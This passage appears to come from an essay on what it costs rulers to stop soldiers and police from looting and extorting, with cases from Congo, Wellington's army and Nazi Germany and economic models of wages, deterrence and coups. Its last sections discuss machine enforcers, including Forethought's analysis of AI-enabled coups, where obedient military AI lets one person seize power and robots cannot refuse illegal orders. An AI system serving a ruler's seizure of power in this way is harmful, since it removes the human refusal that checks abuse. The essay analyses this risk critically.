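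The Lubero court, a mobile court that travelled to where the crimes occurred, tried crimes against civilians. It needed money, transport and technical advice from the UN peacekeeping mission, MONUSCO. Ninety-two defendants, 45 of them soldiers, faced charges that included rape, child abduction and extortion, according to Mukeba wa Mukeba's *MONUSCO supports military justice in trials for sexual violence* (2025). The court sat less than ten kilometres from the front line and convicted 24 soldiers and one civilian. The cases included 14 child rapes. Fines and damages totalled $25,000, according to UN Peacekeeping's *24 soldiers convicted for rape and murder*. Victims and witnesses received legal help and protection, and the court closed some hearings to the public.

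Part of the gap in speed is reasonable, because officers can testify within days that a man left his position, while a rape victim may need protection before she will speak. But the army can also try looters quickly. In July 2024, a tribunal tried 27 soldiers accused of robbing village shops one day after the army detained them. It sentenced 25 to death and acquitted their wives, according to BusinessLIVE's *Congo soldiers sentenced to death for fleeing battle* (2024).

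### Whom the courts serve

These trials suggest that the courts mainly serve the army's need to keep soldiers at the front. But RFI's figure of 381 is not a fair measure of this, because it covers trials over soldiers' conduct in the war against the M23. The published breakdown adds up to 381 without the two death sentences at Lubero. It also leaves out a September 2026 trial, described in allAfrica's *Dix militaires des FARDC condamnés à Walikale* (2026), in which two soldiers received death sentences for murdering a captain.

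Courts do convict soldiers of crimes against civilians, mostly where the UN supports their work. In the year to May 2025, staff of the UN human rights office (OHCHR) supported seven trials that convicted 188 soldiers and 19 police officers of human rights violations, according to its report *Human rights situation and the activities of the United Nations* (2025). The people military courts convicted of sexual violence that year included only 13 soldiers.

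The same office documented 1,107 victims of sexual violence and attributed 30% to the army. That is about 330 people, or 25 for each soldier convicted. If the 30% refers only to the 739 victims of conflict-related violence, there were 17 victims per conviction. The comparison is rough because one soldier may have several victims, several soldiers may attack one person, and courts often try crimes from earlier years. The true ratio would be higher if it included victims the UN never heard about. At least 27% of all the violations the office documented, by every armed group and state force, involved looting or extortion. The office does not report how many soldiers went to prison for either.

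The army could reply that punishing flight protects civilians too. At Minova, and again around Goma in 2025, soldiers robbed people after their units had fallen apart. A battalion probably loots less if fear of a court-martial keeps it together under its officers. Dawn (2025) reports that a court at Lubero sentenced 13 soldiers to death on New Year's Eve 2024 for murder, looting and cowardice, and that the prosecutor said the hearings should help restore trust between the military and the population. Activists in Uvira, a city on the front line, welcomed the conviction of soldiers who had abandoned the hills above it.

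That argument fails for soldiers who rob people while holding their positions. It also fits poorly with the sentences given to senior officers, who were responsible for keeping the units together. A court in Kinshasa gave two generals one year in prison for cowardice over the fall of Goma, while private soldiers received death sentences for the same offence.

### Speed, fairness and appeals

Faster Congolese trials have tended to acquit fewer soldiers. The one-day tribunal of July 2024 acquitted one soldier in 27, and the five-day trial at Musienene acquitted one in 60, excluding six whose cases were still open. The 12-day trial at Walikale acquitted four in 71. At Uvira, a court took more than two weeks to try 112 soldiers accused of abandoning or poorly defending the hills above the city, and acquitted 21 for lack of evidence. It sentenced 27 to death, 54 to five years and ten to six months,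 according to allAfrica's *27 soldats de la Garde républicaine condamnés à mort pour lâcheté* (2026). Four trials with different facts cannot establish a pattern, but a court that decides dozens of capital cases in a week has little time to find out where each soldier was.

The number of defendants at Walikale rose from 54 to 70 or 71 after the trial opened, according to The Rio Times, so some of the men had even less time to prepare. Prosecutors asked for 70 death sentences. The four men acquitted included the regiment's intelligence captain, for whom prosecutors had sought a ten-year sentence.

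Jules Muvweko, the defence lawyer at Musienene, had also defended the soldiers in the one-day trial. He said that "several people have just been convicted for nothing" and accused the judges of siding with the prosecutor. According to Zonebourse's *Deux nouveaux soldats congolais condamnés à mort pour avoir fui les combats*, a soldier was convicted the same week in 2024 of desertion and of murdering an officer's child. He denied the murder and said that his commanders had also fled.

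The soldiers convicted at Lubero on New Year's Eve had five days to appeal. Lawyers announced appeals after several of these trials, but the news reports do not give the outcomes. French and Congolese campaigners who visited about 20 prisons found that prisoners without a lawyer, money or connections could not appeal in practice, according to Africanews' *Death sentences soar in DR Congo after moratorium lifted, report warns* (2026). Some prisoners did not know that a court had sentenced them to death.

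Cases against senior officers can take far longer. In June 2026 the High Military Court convicted Colonel Jean de Dieu Mambweni on appeal of organising the 2017 murder of two UN experts, nine years after the first trial in the case began, according to Human Rights Watch's *War Crime Convictions in DR Congo for UN Experts' Murders*.

### Death sentences without executions

Congo appears to have executed none of these soldiers. Amnesty International recorded no executions there in 2025, and Africanews' *DR Congo sentences 66 soldiers to death for fleeing rebel fighting* (November 2026) reported that officials had announced none since the moratorium ended. Secret executions are possible, but they would do little to deter other soldiers.

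Combined death sentences for civilians and soldiers in the country rose from 122 in 2023 to more than 480 in 2024, then fell to 344 in 2025, according to the campaigners. At least 950 people were on death row, nearly double the number in 2019. *DRC army officer receives death sentence over protest killings* reports that the authorities routinely commuted death sentences to life in prison before the moratorium ended. It covers the case of a colonel convicted over the killing of more than 50 protesters in Goma in 2023.

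A soldier weighing the risk may therefore expect a long stay in a dangerous, overcrowded prison instead of a firing squad. He may not even expect to be held that long. As the M23 advanced in early 2025, 8,065 detainees escaped from prisons in five eastern towns, including 199 accused or convicted of international crimes.

The 3415th regiment is a rough test of whether the sentences work. In May 2026 a court jailed its men who had refused to fight at Pinga. On 1 September another court convicted ten of its soldiers, mostly of cowardice and wasting munitions, and sentenced two to death. Seven weeks later the army arrested dozens more at Walikale. Two rounds of punishment did not keep the regiment in order, though it might have behaved worse without them. The complaint about unpaid bonuses in the first case may also have gone unresolved.

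### Wellington's provosts

Armies that did carry out their sentences also had trouble with looting. The Duke of Wellington commanded British troops in Portugal and Spain for most of the 1808–1814 war against Napoleon's armies there. Both countries were allies, and he needed their farmers to sell him food. Courts-martial had looters flogged or hanged. Provosts followed the army and could punish men on the spot, but Wellington's orders allowed this only for offences the provosts saw themselves.

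Wellington's discipline worked fairly well on the march and badly after victories. In April 1812 his troops stormed Badajoz, a Spanish town held by a French garrison, and sacked it for about three days. He had a gallows put up in the square, and the threat helped end the sack, but the army does not seem to have hanged anyone there.

In June 1813 Wellington beat the French at Vitoria, in northern Spain, and his soldiers found the French army's treasury among its abandoned wagons. He wrote to the government that they had taken about a million pounds, while his paymasters recovered only about 100,000 dollars. Soldiers who should have been resting for the pursuit spent the night searching for plunder. In a letter a few days later he called his common soldiers the scum of the earth.

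The wage formula fits both failures. At Vitoria a lucky soldier could loot many years' pay, and the chance of being caught was close to zero because a handful of provosts faced thousands of soldiers in the dark. Punishments for ordinary theft were no lighter than before. Much of the loot was French government money that the British crown wanted for itself, so the episode is better evidence about losses to the ruler than about harm to Spanish villagers.

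When Wellington invaded southern France that autumn, he changed the punishments, strengthened the provosts, paid for supplies, and sent most of his Spanish troops home because they had no regular pay or food and would have had to plunder. French villagers largely left his army alone, and some preferred it to the French army, which was living off the country. Historians cannot separate the effects of discipline from those of paying for food, because both came at the same time and nobody counted thefts before and after.

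### The decree of May 1941

On 13 May 1941 Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the German armed forces' high command, signed a decree on military justice for the coming invasion and occupation of Soviet territory. It ended the duty to prosecute soldiers for crimes against enemy civilians, even where the act was also a military offence. Commanders were to order a court-martial only where discipline or the safety of the troops required it, for example if a soldier's sexual violence or criminal tendencies threatened to make the unit run wild. The decree also took Soviet civilians out of the courts' jurisdiction and let officers have suspects shot without trial.

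Some commanders worried about discipline before the invasion. The army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, issued a supplement to the decree on 24 May that told officers to prevent arbitrary excesses by individual soldiers. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who was to lead the advance on Moscow, complained in his diary that the decree in practice let any soldier shoot any Russian he took for a partisan. Within days of the invasion General Joachim Lemelsen, who led a panzer corps, issued an order condemning senseless shootings of prisoners and civilians by his men, and had to repeat it before the end of June. He still expected them to shoot partisans and political officers.

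Under the decree, the German army tolerated crimes against Soviet civilians but still punished its soldiers severely for other offences. It executed about 15,000 of them during the war, against 48 in the First World War, according to the historian Omer Bartov's *Hitler's Army* (1991). Bartov argues that the freedom to abuse civilians helped soldiers put up with this severity. An army can therefore be very strict about desertion and still let its soldiers do almost anything to civilians, so Congo's death sentences do not necessarily show that civilians are protected.

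The decree is weaker evidence about what happens when a ruler stops punishing looters. The same leadership told the army to feed itself from Soviet farms and to kill whole categories of people, so most of the violence was ordered. Courts also still tried some soldiers for looting and rape, usually when a commander thought their conduct harmed the army. The officers' complaints suggest that they expected more private violence without the threat of trial, but the complaints do not show how much more there was.

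### Certainty against severity

A ruler who cannot catch many looters might try to deter them by punishing the few he catches more harshly. If he pays no wage premium, the punishment has to be as bad for the soldier as losing the premium would have been. For takings of $50, it must be equivalent to losing $450 if the probability of detection is 0.1, and $4,950 if it is 0.01. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that, on this reasoning, harsh but rare punishment appears to save a ruler money, because he spends less on police and loses little by raising the penalty.

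Severe punishment can make up for rare detection only if soldiers weigh small risks accurately, and many people treat a one-in-a-hundred chance as no chance at all. Harsh penalties can also make detection less likely. A sergeant who would report a friend facing a week in the cells may keep quiet if the friend would hang, and a commander may not want to lose the soldier.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on civilian crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters far more than the length of the sentence. In an experiment in Hawaii, judges jailed offenders on probation for a few days immediately after every failed drug test or missed appointment. A year later, police had arrested 21% of them for new crimes, against 47% of a comparison group on ordinary probation. A larger trial at four sites on the American mainland,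 published in 2016, found no such improvement overall. Soldiers in retreat would also be harder to punish this quickly, because they are harder to find than people on probation.

The best test of deterrence in an army comes from British soldiers in the First World War. Courts-martial condemned more than 3,000 of them to death, but the commander-in-chief confirmed only about 12% of the sentences. In *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty?*, the economist Daniel Chen found that the details of a case did little to predict who was executed. He could therefore use trial records and the military police's lists of wanted men to compare how soon another soldier from the same unit went absent after an execution and after a reprieve.

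Chen found limited evidence that executing deserters reduced later absences. Executing Irish soldiers, whatever their crime, increased absences, particularly among other Irish soldiers. He explains this with a model in which people obey partly because they think the authority over them is legitimate. A soldier who sees the army shoot a man unfairly has less reason to obey it, even if he is more afraid.

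For Congo, this suggests that starting to carry out the death sentences would gain the army little, and could backfire if soldiers from one region or ethnic group believed that the courts were singling them out. Chen compares execution with reprieve for men the army had already caught and condemned, so his results show the effect of harsher punishment, not of catching more deserters. The soldiers he studied were also fighting in a stable army with regular meals, and most of the condemned men had committed offences against the army.

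No study appears to measure the effect of courts-martial or summary punishment on looting. The Sierra Leone survey comes closest, but its measure of abuse included more than theft. A better test would compare looting by similar units, some of which had seen looters punished. Congo's mobile courts might allow such a test, since they reach some towns and not others. But the UN sends them where the crimes are worst, so a simple comparison would make the courts look useless or even harmful.

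## What restraint costs the ruler

A ruler who wants to stop predation has to pay for higher wages, payroll offices, inspectors, military police, trials and prisons. He also loses the service of the soldiers he locks up, and perhaps the support of officers who were profiting from the abuse.

### Congo's pay rise

Wages are usually the largest expense. When Congo doubled the pay of soldiers and police in March 2025, a military official and a government source put the cost for that year at $500 million, according to Reuters' *Congo faces rising military costs, tax shortfall in revised 'combat budget'* (2025). That was about 3% of the revised $17.2 billion budget, or about $1,900 for each of the 260,000 soldiers and other security personnel in the budget law.

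The headcount of 260,000 is probably too low. The raise covered only about nine months of 2025, so $500 million would have given each person an extra $214 a month, more than doubling an average wage of $100 to $200 could add. A Senate report in May 2025 counted 268,602 people in the army alone, and auditors later examined 158,000 police files. Divided among all these soldiers and police, the raise is about $130 a month, which fits the official wages. A full year would then cost about $670 million, or nearly 4% of the budget.

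Some of this money does nothing to reduce predation. The Senate report listed more than 36,000 army personnel as inactive, and if they all still draw pay, their raise costs about $56 million a year. Raising pay only for the 74,000 soldiers deployed in combat zones would have cost about $115 million a year, though it would have left out the police. Valery Madianga, a Congolese expert on public finances, told Corey-Boulet that the government was paying for the raise outside the budget, so nobody could monitor how many people received it.

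The inactive personnel include 3,618 retired soldiers to whom the state owes $145 million in benefits, or about $40,000 each. Unpaid pensions rule out what might have been a cheaper way to keep soldiers honest. *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, Aidt's 2003 survey of the research, describes Becker and Stigler's scheme, in which officials would pay an entrance fee, receive interest on it as extra salary, and get it back as a pension if the government never caught them stealing. But a soldier who sees retired comrades waiting for their money has little reason to stay honest for the sake of a pension.

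Doubling pay may also be too little. Wadho (2012), in *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, cites a comparison of low-income countries in which corruption almost disappeared where officials earned two to eight times the manufacturing wage. If a Congolese factory worker earns $100 a month, paying all 427,000 soldiers and police two to eight times that would cost $1 billion to $4.1 billion a year, or 6 to 24% of the budget. The comparison probably overstates the effect of pay, because countries that pay officials well may also have better courts and auditors.

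Only the part of a soldier's wage above what the ruler must pay to attract and keep recruits is a cost of deterring theft. Task & Purpose's *A new study says troops might be overpaid* describes research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that US Army pay had risen above the 70th percentile of civilian pay. The Pentagon chose that benchmark to recruit and retain soldiers, not to keep them honest.

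### Inspectors, trials and prisons

The other expenses are much smaller. *Evaluation of UNDP's Support to Mobile Courts* (Rispo, 2014) covers courts in eastern Congo that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) helped fund. A 15-day session to try 16 people in eight cases had a budget of $25,000, or about $1,560 for each accused. Daily allowances for court staff took 70% of the budget, and travel for victims and witnesses took about 20%. The UN peacekeeping mission provided security and transport, often by helicopter, outside this budget.

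Sierra Leone's travelling courts closed cases for about $60 each. They handled many civil disputes and minor crimes, often with a single magistrate, whereas a Congolese military court needs a judge and four lay assessors, plus lawyers and interpreters.

Foreign donors paid the whole cost of Congo's mobile courts, and Rispo doubted that the courts could continue without them. Donors also influenced which crimes the courts tried. UNDP funded a session only if it included a minimum number of sexual violence cases, so a town where soldiers had looted but not committed sexual violence was less likely to get one.

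Governments seldom publish separate figures for military police, military prisons or payroll offices. A senior Congolese finance official told Reuters that most of the country's exceptional security spending was handled outside the formal budget and that even his ministry did not have "full visibility". The table below therefore uses reported costs for the pay rise and the mobile courts, and assumptions for everything else.

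| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled pay | Reported cost, extended to 12 months | $670 million |
| Inspectors | One for every 100 enforcers, at $1,000 a month | $51 million |
| Prisoners | 5,000 held at any time, at $100 a month each, plus $260 a month for a replacement | $22 million |
| Trials | 5,000 accused, at twice the mobile courts' budget to allow for transport and security | $16 million |
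| Military police | One for every 100 soldiers, at $260 a month | $8 million |
| Payroll | Bank charges of $1 a month for each person | $5 million |

Everything except pay costs about $100 million, or 15% as much as the raise. Even at three times that amount, it would cost less than half as much as the raise. A rich country's system costs far more. In the early 2020s, Congress gave about $16 million a year just to the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the five-judge court at the top of the American military justice system.

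A poor government could therefore afford many more trials than it holds. Congolese courts convicted 71 soldiers of human rights offences in 2022, according to The Ghana Report's *Mobile court offers rare chance of justice for DRC rape victims*. At the mobile courts' rate, trying that many people would cost about $110,000, roughly what the 2025 pay rise cost every two hours. Money may limit how many remote towns a court can reach, but it does not explain why a government that can afford a $670 million raise leaves these trials to donors. Inspectors and courts also threaten the income of officers the ruler needs.

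### How Ghana's raise spread

Raising pay for soldiers or police can lead other public workers to demand the same. In 2010 Ghana doubled police wages under a pay scale called the single spine, which it intended to extend to the rest of the public service, but the groups that moved to the scale later did not get a similar raise. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang report that prison officers, teachers, doctors, and civil and local government staff protested, threatened to strike or went on strike.

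The government's wage bill rose by 47% in 2012. Many people blamed the new pay scale, but the IMF (2013) said at the time that much of the increase was still unexplained, and urged an audit of the payroll. The police raise was already in the 2011 wage bill, so it cannot have directly caused the increase, which must have come mostly from other workers' raises, back pay and new or false names on the payroll. 2012 was also an election year, when governments tend to spend more.

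The new pay scale still explains a good part of the overspending. Deferred payments under it were twice what the supplementary budget had allowed for. The government had planned for a deficit of 6.7% of GDP and ended up with about 12%. Oxford Business Group's *Building stability* attributes 2.7 points of the overshoot, about half, to the roll-out. *Estimating the Fiscal Costs of Implementing Ghana's Single Pay Spine Reform*, a World Bank paper written before the reform, had forecast that the bill for basic pay would rise by almost 50%.

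Ghana was reforming pay for all public workers when it raised police wages, and the promise of a common scale probably made the other workers' claims harder to refuse. Its experience therefore doesn't show what a police raise costs without such a reform. Still, even small raises for other workers can add a lot to the cost. If police wages are a tenth of the public wage bill, doubling them adds 10%. If that raise helps everyone else win 10% more, that adds another 9%, which nearly doubles the cost of the policy. Raises for other workers, such as teachers, do nothing to stop police extorting drivers, and in Ghana the police kept taking bribes even after their own raise.

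### Officers who lose income

The money a ruler spends on honest enforcement does not necessarily go to the people who lose from it. At Kinshasa's police stations, bribes came to about four times the fines. If the ruler stopped the bribes and tried to compensate everyone in full for the lost bribes, returning all the fines to the police would cover only about a quarter of the cost.

A ruler could decline to compensate those who lose income from reform, but in Kinshasa they would include some of the senior officials who would have to carry it out. In an army, such people command troops. An officer who has lost his roadblock income may enforce the new rules badly, take his men over to a rebel group, as Congolese officers have done several times, or support a rival to the ruler.

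The lower ranks can resist too, as Spain's generals in the Low Countries found. Punishing soldiers or police is most dangerous for a ruler when he needs them to put down protests or hold a front line, because they know he cannot easily replace them. He then has good reason to forgive looting.

### An army strong enough to take over

Paying soldiers well does not by itself make them a threat to the ruler, according to *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010). In its model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority and can build an army to keep the majority from power. The elite can go without an army and allow democracy, pay an army little and risk a coup, or pay soldiers enough that a coup is not worth attempting.

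Suppose that a coup succeeds with probability $\gamma$, and that each soldier then receives $w^M$ a year from a military government. If the coup fails, the country becomes a democracy, the army is disbanded and he earns $a^L$ as an ordinary worker. Let $\beta$ be the value he puts on a dollar next year relative to a dollar today. The lowest wage that prevents a coup is

$$w^P = \beta\left[\gamma w^M + (1-\gamma)a^L\right]$$

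The expression in brackets is a soldier's expected yearly income from joining a coup. Plotters forfeit this year's wage, so he receives this income only from next year, and multiplying by $\beta$ accounts for the delay.

The elite has to pay soldiers enough to prevent a coup, and a stronger army has to be paid more because its coup is more likely to succeed. Suppose an ordinary worker earns 1, a soldier in a military government gets 10, and $\beta$ is 0.95. If a coup has a 30% chance of success, the elite has to pay each soldier about 3.5 times a worker's income. If the chance is 60%, it has to pay about 6.1 times.

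The model doesn't include looting, but it suggests how restraining soldiers might still endanger a ruler. A soldier who is paid on time, trained, and used to obeying his officers is less likely to rob people, but he is probably also more useful in a coup. If reform raised a coup's chance of success from 30% to 60%, the ruler would have to raise pay by almost three-quarters to stay as safe as before. Mobutu may have survived his unpaid soldiers' looting because they weren't organised enough to take over the government.

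The wage that prevents a coup could also deter theft, so a ruler who already pays it might get honest soldiers at no extra cost. In practice, though, the money tends not to reach the soldiers who steal. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's model assumes that all soldiers earn the same, but they acknowledge that real armies are more likely to look after senior officers. Rulers also tend to favour guard units in the capital, which could seize the palace, over the troops in distant provinces who loot villages.

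Natural resources such as Congo's gold and coltan increase what a coup leader could seize, but they also give the ruler more money to buy loyalty, so their overall effect is unclear. The cheapest option in the model is to have no army, but a ruler who faces an armed rebellion cannot do this. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy, while neighbouring countries with strong armies went through military dictatorships.

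### Deliberately low wages

A ruler might also save money by paying so little that only dishonest people take the job. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, compare three ways to pay tax inspectors. The government can match what an inspector could earn elsewhere, pay him enough to deter bribery, or pay him a "capitulation wage", which is less than he could earn elsewhere, and accept that he will make up the difference in bribes. The best option is whichever brings in the most tax after administrative costs.

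Suppose an inspector checks one firm a month. A firm that owes tax owes $1,000, and will pay a bribe of $250 to avoid it. Auditors catch half of all bribes, and the government then collects the tax and fires the inspector. He could earn $100 elsewhere, so by Becker and Stigler's formula it takes a wage of $350 to keep him honest. If every applicant would take bribes when it paid to, the government's average monthly gain is roughly:

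| Wage | One firm in five owes tax | Every firm owes tax |
|---|---|---|
| $350, which deters bribes | –$150 | $650 |
| $100, the same as elsewhere | $0 | $400 |
| Capitulation wage | $30 | $500 |

The capitulation wage is about $72 where few firms owe tax, and zero where all of them do, because bribes then provide the inspector's whole income. When few firms owe tax, the honest wage wastes money, since the government pays it every month to deter a bribe that the inspector could take only one month in five. If half the applicants were honest, paying $100 would bring in about $50 and beat the capitulation wage. According to Aidt's survey, too, capitulation wages are the best choice when few people owe tax and most potential collectors are corruptible.

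Aidt thinks that the very low pay of officials in many poor countries suggests that governments often use capitulation wages, though these governments may simply be short of money. Wadho quotes a tax inspector in Pakistan who said his official duties cost him 6,000 rupees a month in petrol, paper and postage. "Am I mad to pay it from my pocket?" he asked, adding that the government knew everything. Whether or not anyone planned this, the government saved on running costs as well as wages, as Congo's army did when its commanders used ghost soldiers' pay to run their units.

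Besley and McLaren's argument is much weaker for soldiers than for tax inspectors. A bribed inspector costs the government some tax, and it gets part of that back when auditors catch him. A looting soldier can ruin a farm to take a goat, and catching him brings in no revenue. The model assumes a government that cares only about net tax revenue, but a ruler fighting rebels also has to consider losing the population's help. A wage that attracts only dishonest men is also more dangerous when those men are armed.

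Besley and McLaren also treat the probability of detection as fixed. Wadho lets the government choose how much to spend on monitoring, and finds that low wages and tolerated corruption are the better choice only when monitoring is expensive. When monitoring is cheap, the government can deter bribes by auditing more, without paying a wage premium.

Wadho also allows for the fact that an official is harder to catch when his colleagues are corrupt too. In simplified form, if the government's effort would catch a lone thief with probability $\sigma$, and a share $m$ of his colleagues also steal, then

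$$p = \sigma(1-m)$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the detection probability is 0.5 in an honest force and 0.1 in one where 80% of officers steal. In the earlier one-month example, the wage that deters the police officer from extortion is $150 in the honest force and $550 in the corrupt one. A ruler may therefore find it too expensive to reform a force once most officers steal, even though he could have kept the same force honest cheaply. A short crackdown that greatly reduced the number of officers who steal might cost less than paying the high wage forever.

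### Letting officials steal from the state instead

A government might tolerate one kind of theft to prevent a worse one. Fan, Lin and Treisman (2010) argue that embezzling public money often does less economic damage than demanding bribes. An official allowed to embezzle loses more if he is dismissed for taking bribes, so the embezzled money works like a wage premium. They think this describes China, where officials' misuse of public funds appears to be widespread.

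The bargain works only if the stolen money comes from somewhere harmless and the ruler actually punishes bribery. In an army, the public money a commander can steal is often meant for his soldiers' wages and food. If the ruler lets him take it in return for leaving civilians alone, his hungry soldiers will probably rob the civilians instead.

Bribes can also be defended as a reward for finding violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate him and that society should eliminate it. Harsher penalties for corruption can increase pollution in the model, because an inspector who can no longer profit from what he finds has less reason to look. According to a summary by Muwatin, an institute at Birzeit University in the West Bank, the better remedy is to make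 reporting or fining a polluter pay the inspector more than the bribe does.

Mookherjee and Png assume a government that cares about everyone's welfare, so we can infer little from their conclusion about what a selfish ruler would do. Their remedy also requires something to count, and a soldier who doesn't rob a shop produces nothing to count. *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell 2001) shows that rewards for reporting violations reduce bribery but encourage enforcers to frame innocent people. When Colombia's army rewarded soldiers for combat kills, some murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat.

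### When a self-interested ruler would pay

Suppose a soldier could earn $100 a month elsewhere and can steal $50 a month in the ruler's service. If the ruler tolerates the theft, he can hire the soldier for $50. To prevent it, he must pay $100, plus a premium of $15 if the soldier expects to serve for ten months and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If supervision costs another $20, restraint costs the ruler $85 a month more than toleration, so it is worth paying for only if each dollar the soldier steals costs the ruler at least $1.70.

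The ruler will seldom lose that much in taxes. Congo's revised budget forecast tax revenue of 12.5% of GDP, so its treasury loses about 12.5 cents when looting prevents a dollar of output. To cause a loss that large at that rate, a soldier would have to prevent nearly $14 of output for every dollar he stole. This is possible where farmers abandon their fields, but unlikely for ordinary roadblock tolls.

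The threat of losing a war is a stronger reason to pay soldiers well. The IMF's representative in Congo told Reuters that the fighting and the loss of territory in the east could account for a 4% shortfall in expected tax revenue. Even if taxes had funded the entire $17.2 billion budget, the shortfall would be under $700 million a year, about the same as the cost of the pay rise. But exceptional security spending reached an estimated $1 billion in the first four months of 2025. At that rate, the raise would cover its full-year cost if better behavior by soldiers shortened the war by about three months. Nobody knows whether higher pay would shorten the war, and the money might have been better spent on food and ammunition, since army officials were still reporting shortages of both.

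A ruler is most likely to pay for restraint if he faces a serious armed rival, needs information from the people his soldiers rob, or has foreign backers who would withdraw support over abuses. He also has to expect to stay in power long enough to benefit. A ruler who gets his revenue from mines and has no serious rival has much less reason to spend the money. One who fears his own generals more than the rebels may think reform would make him less safe.

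A ruler can also restrain some units and not others. Protecting only the districts that pay taxes or support the government is cheaper than protecting everyone, and he loses little when soldiers rob people who were never going to support him. Seventeenth-century France similarly protected its own villages but not foreign ones. So even a ruler who would profit from restraint may not protect the people most exposed to predation.

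Congo's government raised pay only once it was losing the war, which was too late for many of its employees in the east. A year after Goma fell, government workers there were crossing into Rwanda to withdraw their salaries, according to *Congo civil servants traveling to Rwanda for salaries* (Oti 2026).

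## The claim that machine enforcers have no private appetites

Most of what a ruler spends on restraint goes to stop enforcers taking things for themselves. A machine has no use for a goat or a bribe, so replacing soldiers and police with machines might seem to make the spending unnecessary. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Enforcers loot, extort and rape to satisfy private appetites.
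2. Machines have no private appetites.
3. So a ruler needs no pay, supervision or courts to stop machines from preying on people.

In the Becker-Stigler formula, the wage premium that keeps an enforcer honest rises in proportion to what he could steal. If a machine gains nothing from theft, it needs no premium, even if nobody is watching. This would help most in places like Minova, where the officers had disappeared and a looter had almost no chance of getting caught.

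### Arkin's case for ethical robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the fullest version of this argument around 2010, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expected robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified whom it is facing. Its designers can leave out fear, anger and the wish to avenge a friend.

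Arkin's evidence about soldiers came largely from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had needlessly hit or kicked civilians or damaged Iraqis' property. Only 43% of the soldiers and 30% of the marines said they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property. An army that depends on soldiers to report one another will therefore miss much of this abuse. Arkin suggested that robots working alongside soldiers could report such abuse, and that their presence might deter some of it.

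Arkin also listed twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from a book by Hugo Slim. They include revenge, lust for power, and profit, which covers looting. Arkin considered these ways of thinking alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so.

But about half of the twelve are reasons a government might have, such as terrorising a population into obedience or killing people who might later take up arms. A robot does not need to share these reasons to carry out the plans of someone who does. The list also includes accidents, which a robot can cause.

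Arkin acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the laws of war into rules that a machine could apply, or built sensors that could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin (2015) later opposed a ban on autonomous weapons but supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the weapons could protect civilians. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them. He would have limited the robots to narrow missions, such as clearing a room or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone, and to wars between states, where they would meet few civilians.

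Soldiers and police mostly rob people at checkpoints, on patrol and in towns they occupy. Arkin's limits would have kept robots out of most of these places, so even he did not propose replacing the troops most likely to loot.

Governments did not adopt the moratorium. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 and had produced no treaty by 2024. Armies have since bought drones in very large numbers, but without the ethical judgement that Arkin wanted to build in. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a group that researches the risks of advanced AI, designers build today's military AI systems only to follow instructions and leave operators responsible for obeying the law. An operator is a person who directs, programs, maintains or buys automated enforcers.

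### Why loyal machines worry Forethought

Forethought accepts that machines could be more obedient than people and treats this as a danger. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help him. If machines replaced them and obeyed only him, he could seize power, or keep it, without persuading anyone. He would not need to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

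For a ruler who cares only about his own position, avoiding the cost of soldiers' loyalty is a better reason to buy machines than preventing looting. In the coup model described earlier, he has to pay each soldier about 3.5 times a worker's income when a coup has a 30% chance of success, while a machine does not need to be paid to stay loyal.

Forethought's scenario requires robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development. Neither existed when Forethought wrote. Forethought expects people to press for military systems that obey the law, but it worries that in a crisis an army might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

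### "Robots don't rape"

At the Geneva talks in May 2014, several supporters of autonomous weapons argued that robots, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who was there, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the International Criminal Court's definition of rape includes forced penetration with an object, which a machine could carry out. Her main objection was that states have often ordered rape in war, whereas these supporters assumed that undisciplined soldiers commit it on their own. Pakistan's army raped tens of thousands of women on orders during Bangladesh's war of secession, and in Bosnia commanders threatened soldiers with castration and death if they refused to rape.

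Carpenter also cites data collected by the political scientist Dara Cohen on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. In 67 of them, state forces were reported to have committed rape. That does not show that the states ordered it, since the soldiers at Minova also belonged to a state army and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ordered them to rape. In 85% of those 67 wars, there were also reports of rape in detention, which is stronger evidence of official involvement because a prison commander can usually find out what his guards do.

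In *Rape During Civil War* (2016), Cohen argues that armed groups that abduct their recruits use gang rape to bind strangers together. Such rape is neither ordered nor simply a matter of individual lust. An army of machines would not need this bonding, so this kind of rape would probably disappear along with the human soldiers.

Predation comes from private appetites almost by definition, since it means abuse for the enforcer's own gain. But as Carpenter points out in reply, predation is only part of the harm enforcers do to civilians. Machines might not have abused the women of Minova, but they would still have burned the towns of the Palatinate, because the French army did that on its government's orders.

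Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), add that a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an illegal order to rape. *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?* (2015) also objects that arms lobbyists and manufacturers use the campaign against rape to find new markets. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether robots would commit fewer abuses. Their earlier post, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2015), makes the more useful criticism that the argument for robots assumes the technology always works as intended.

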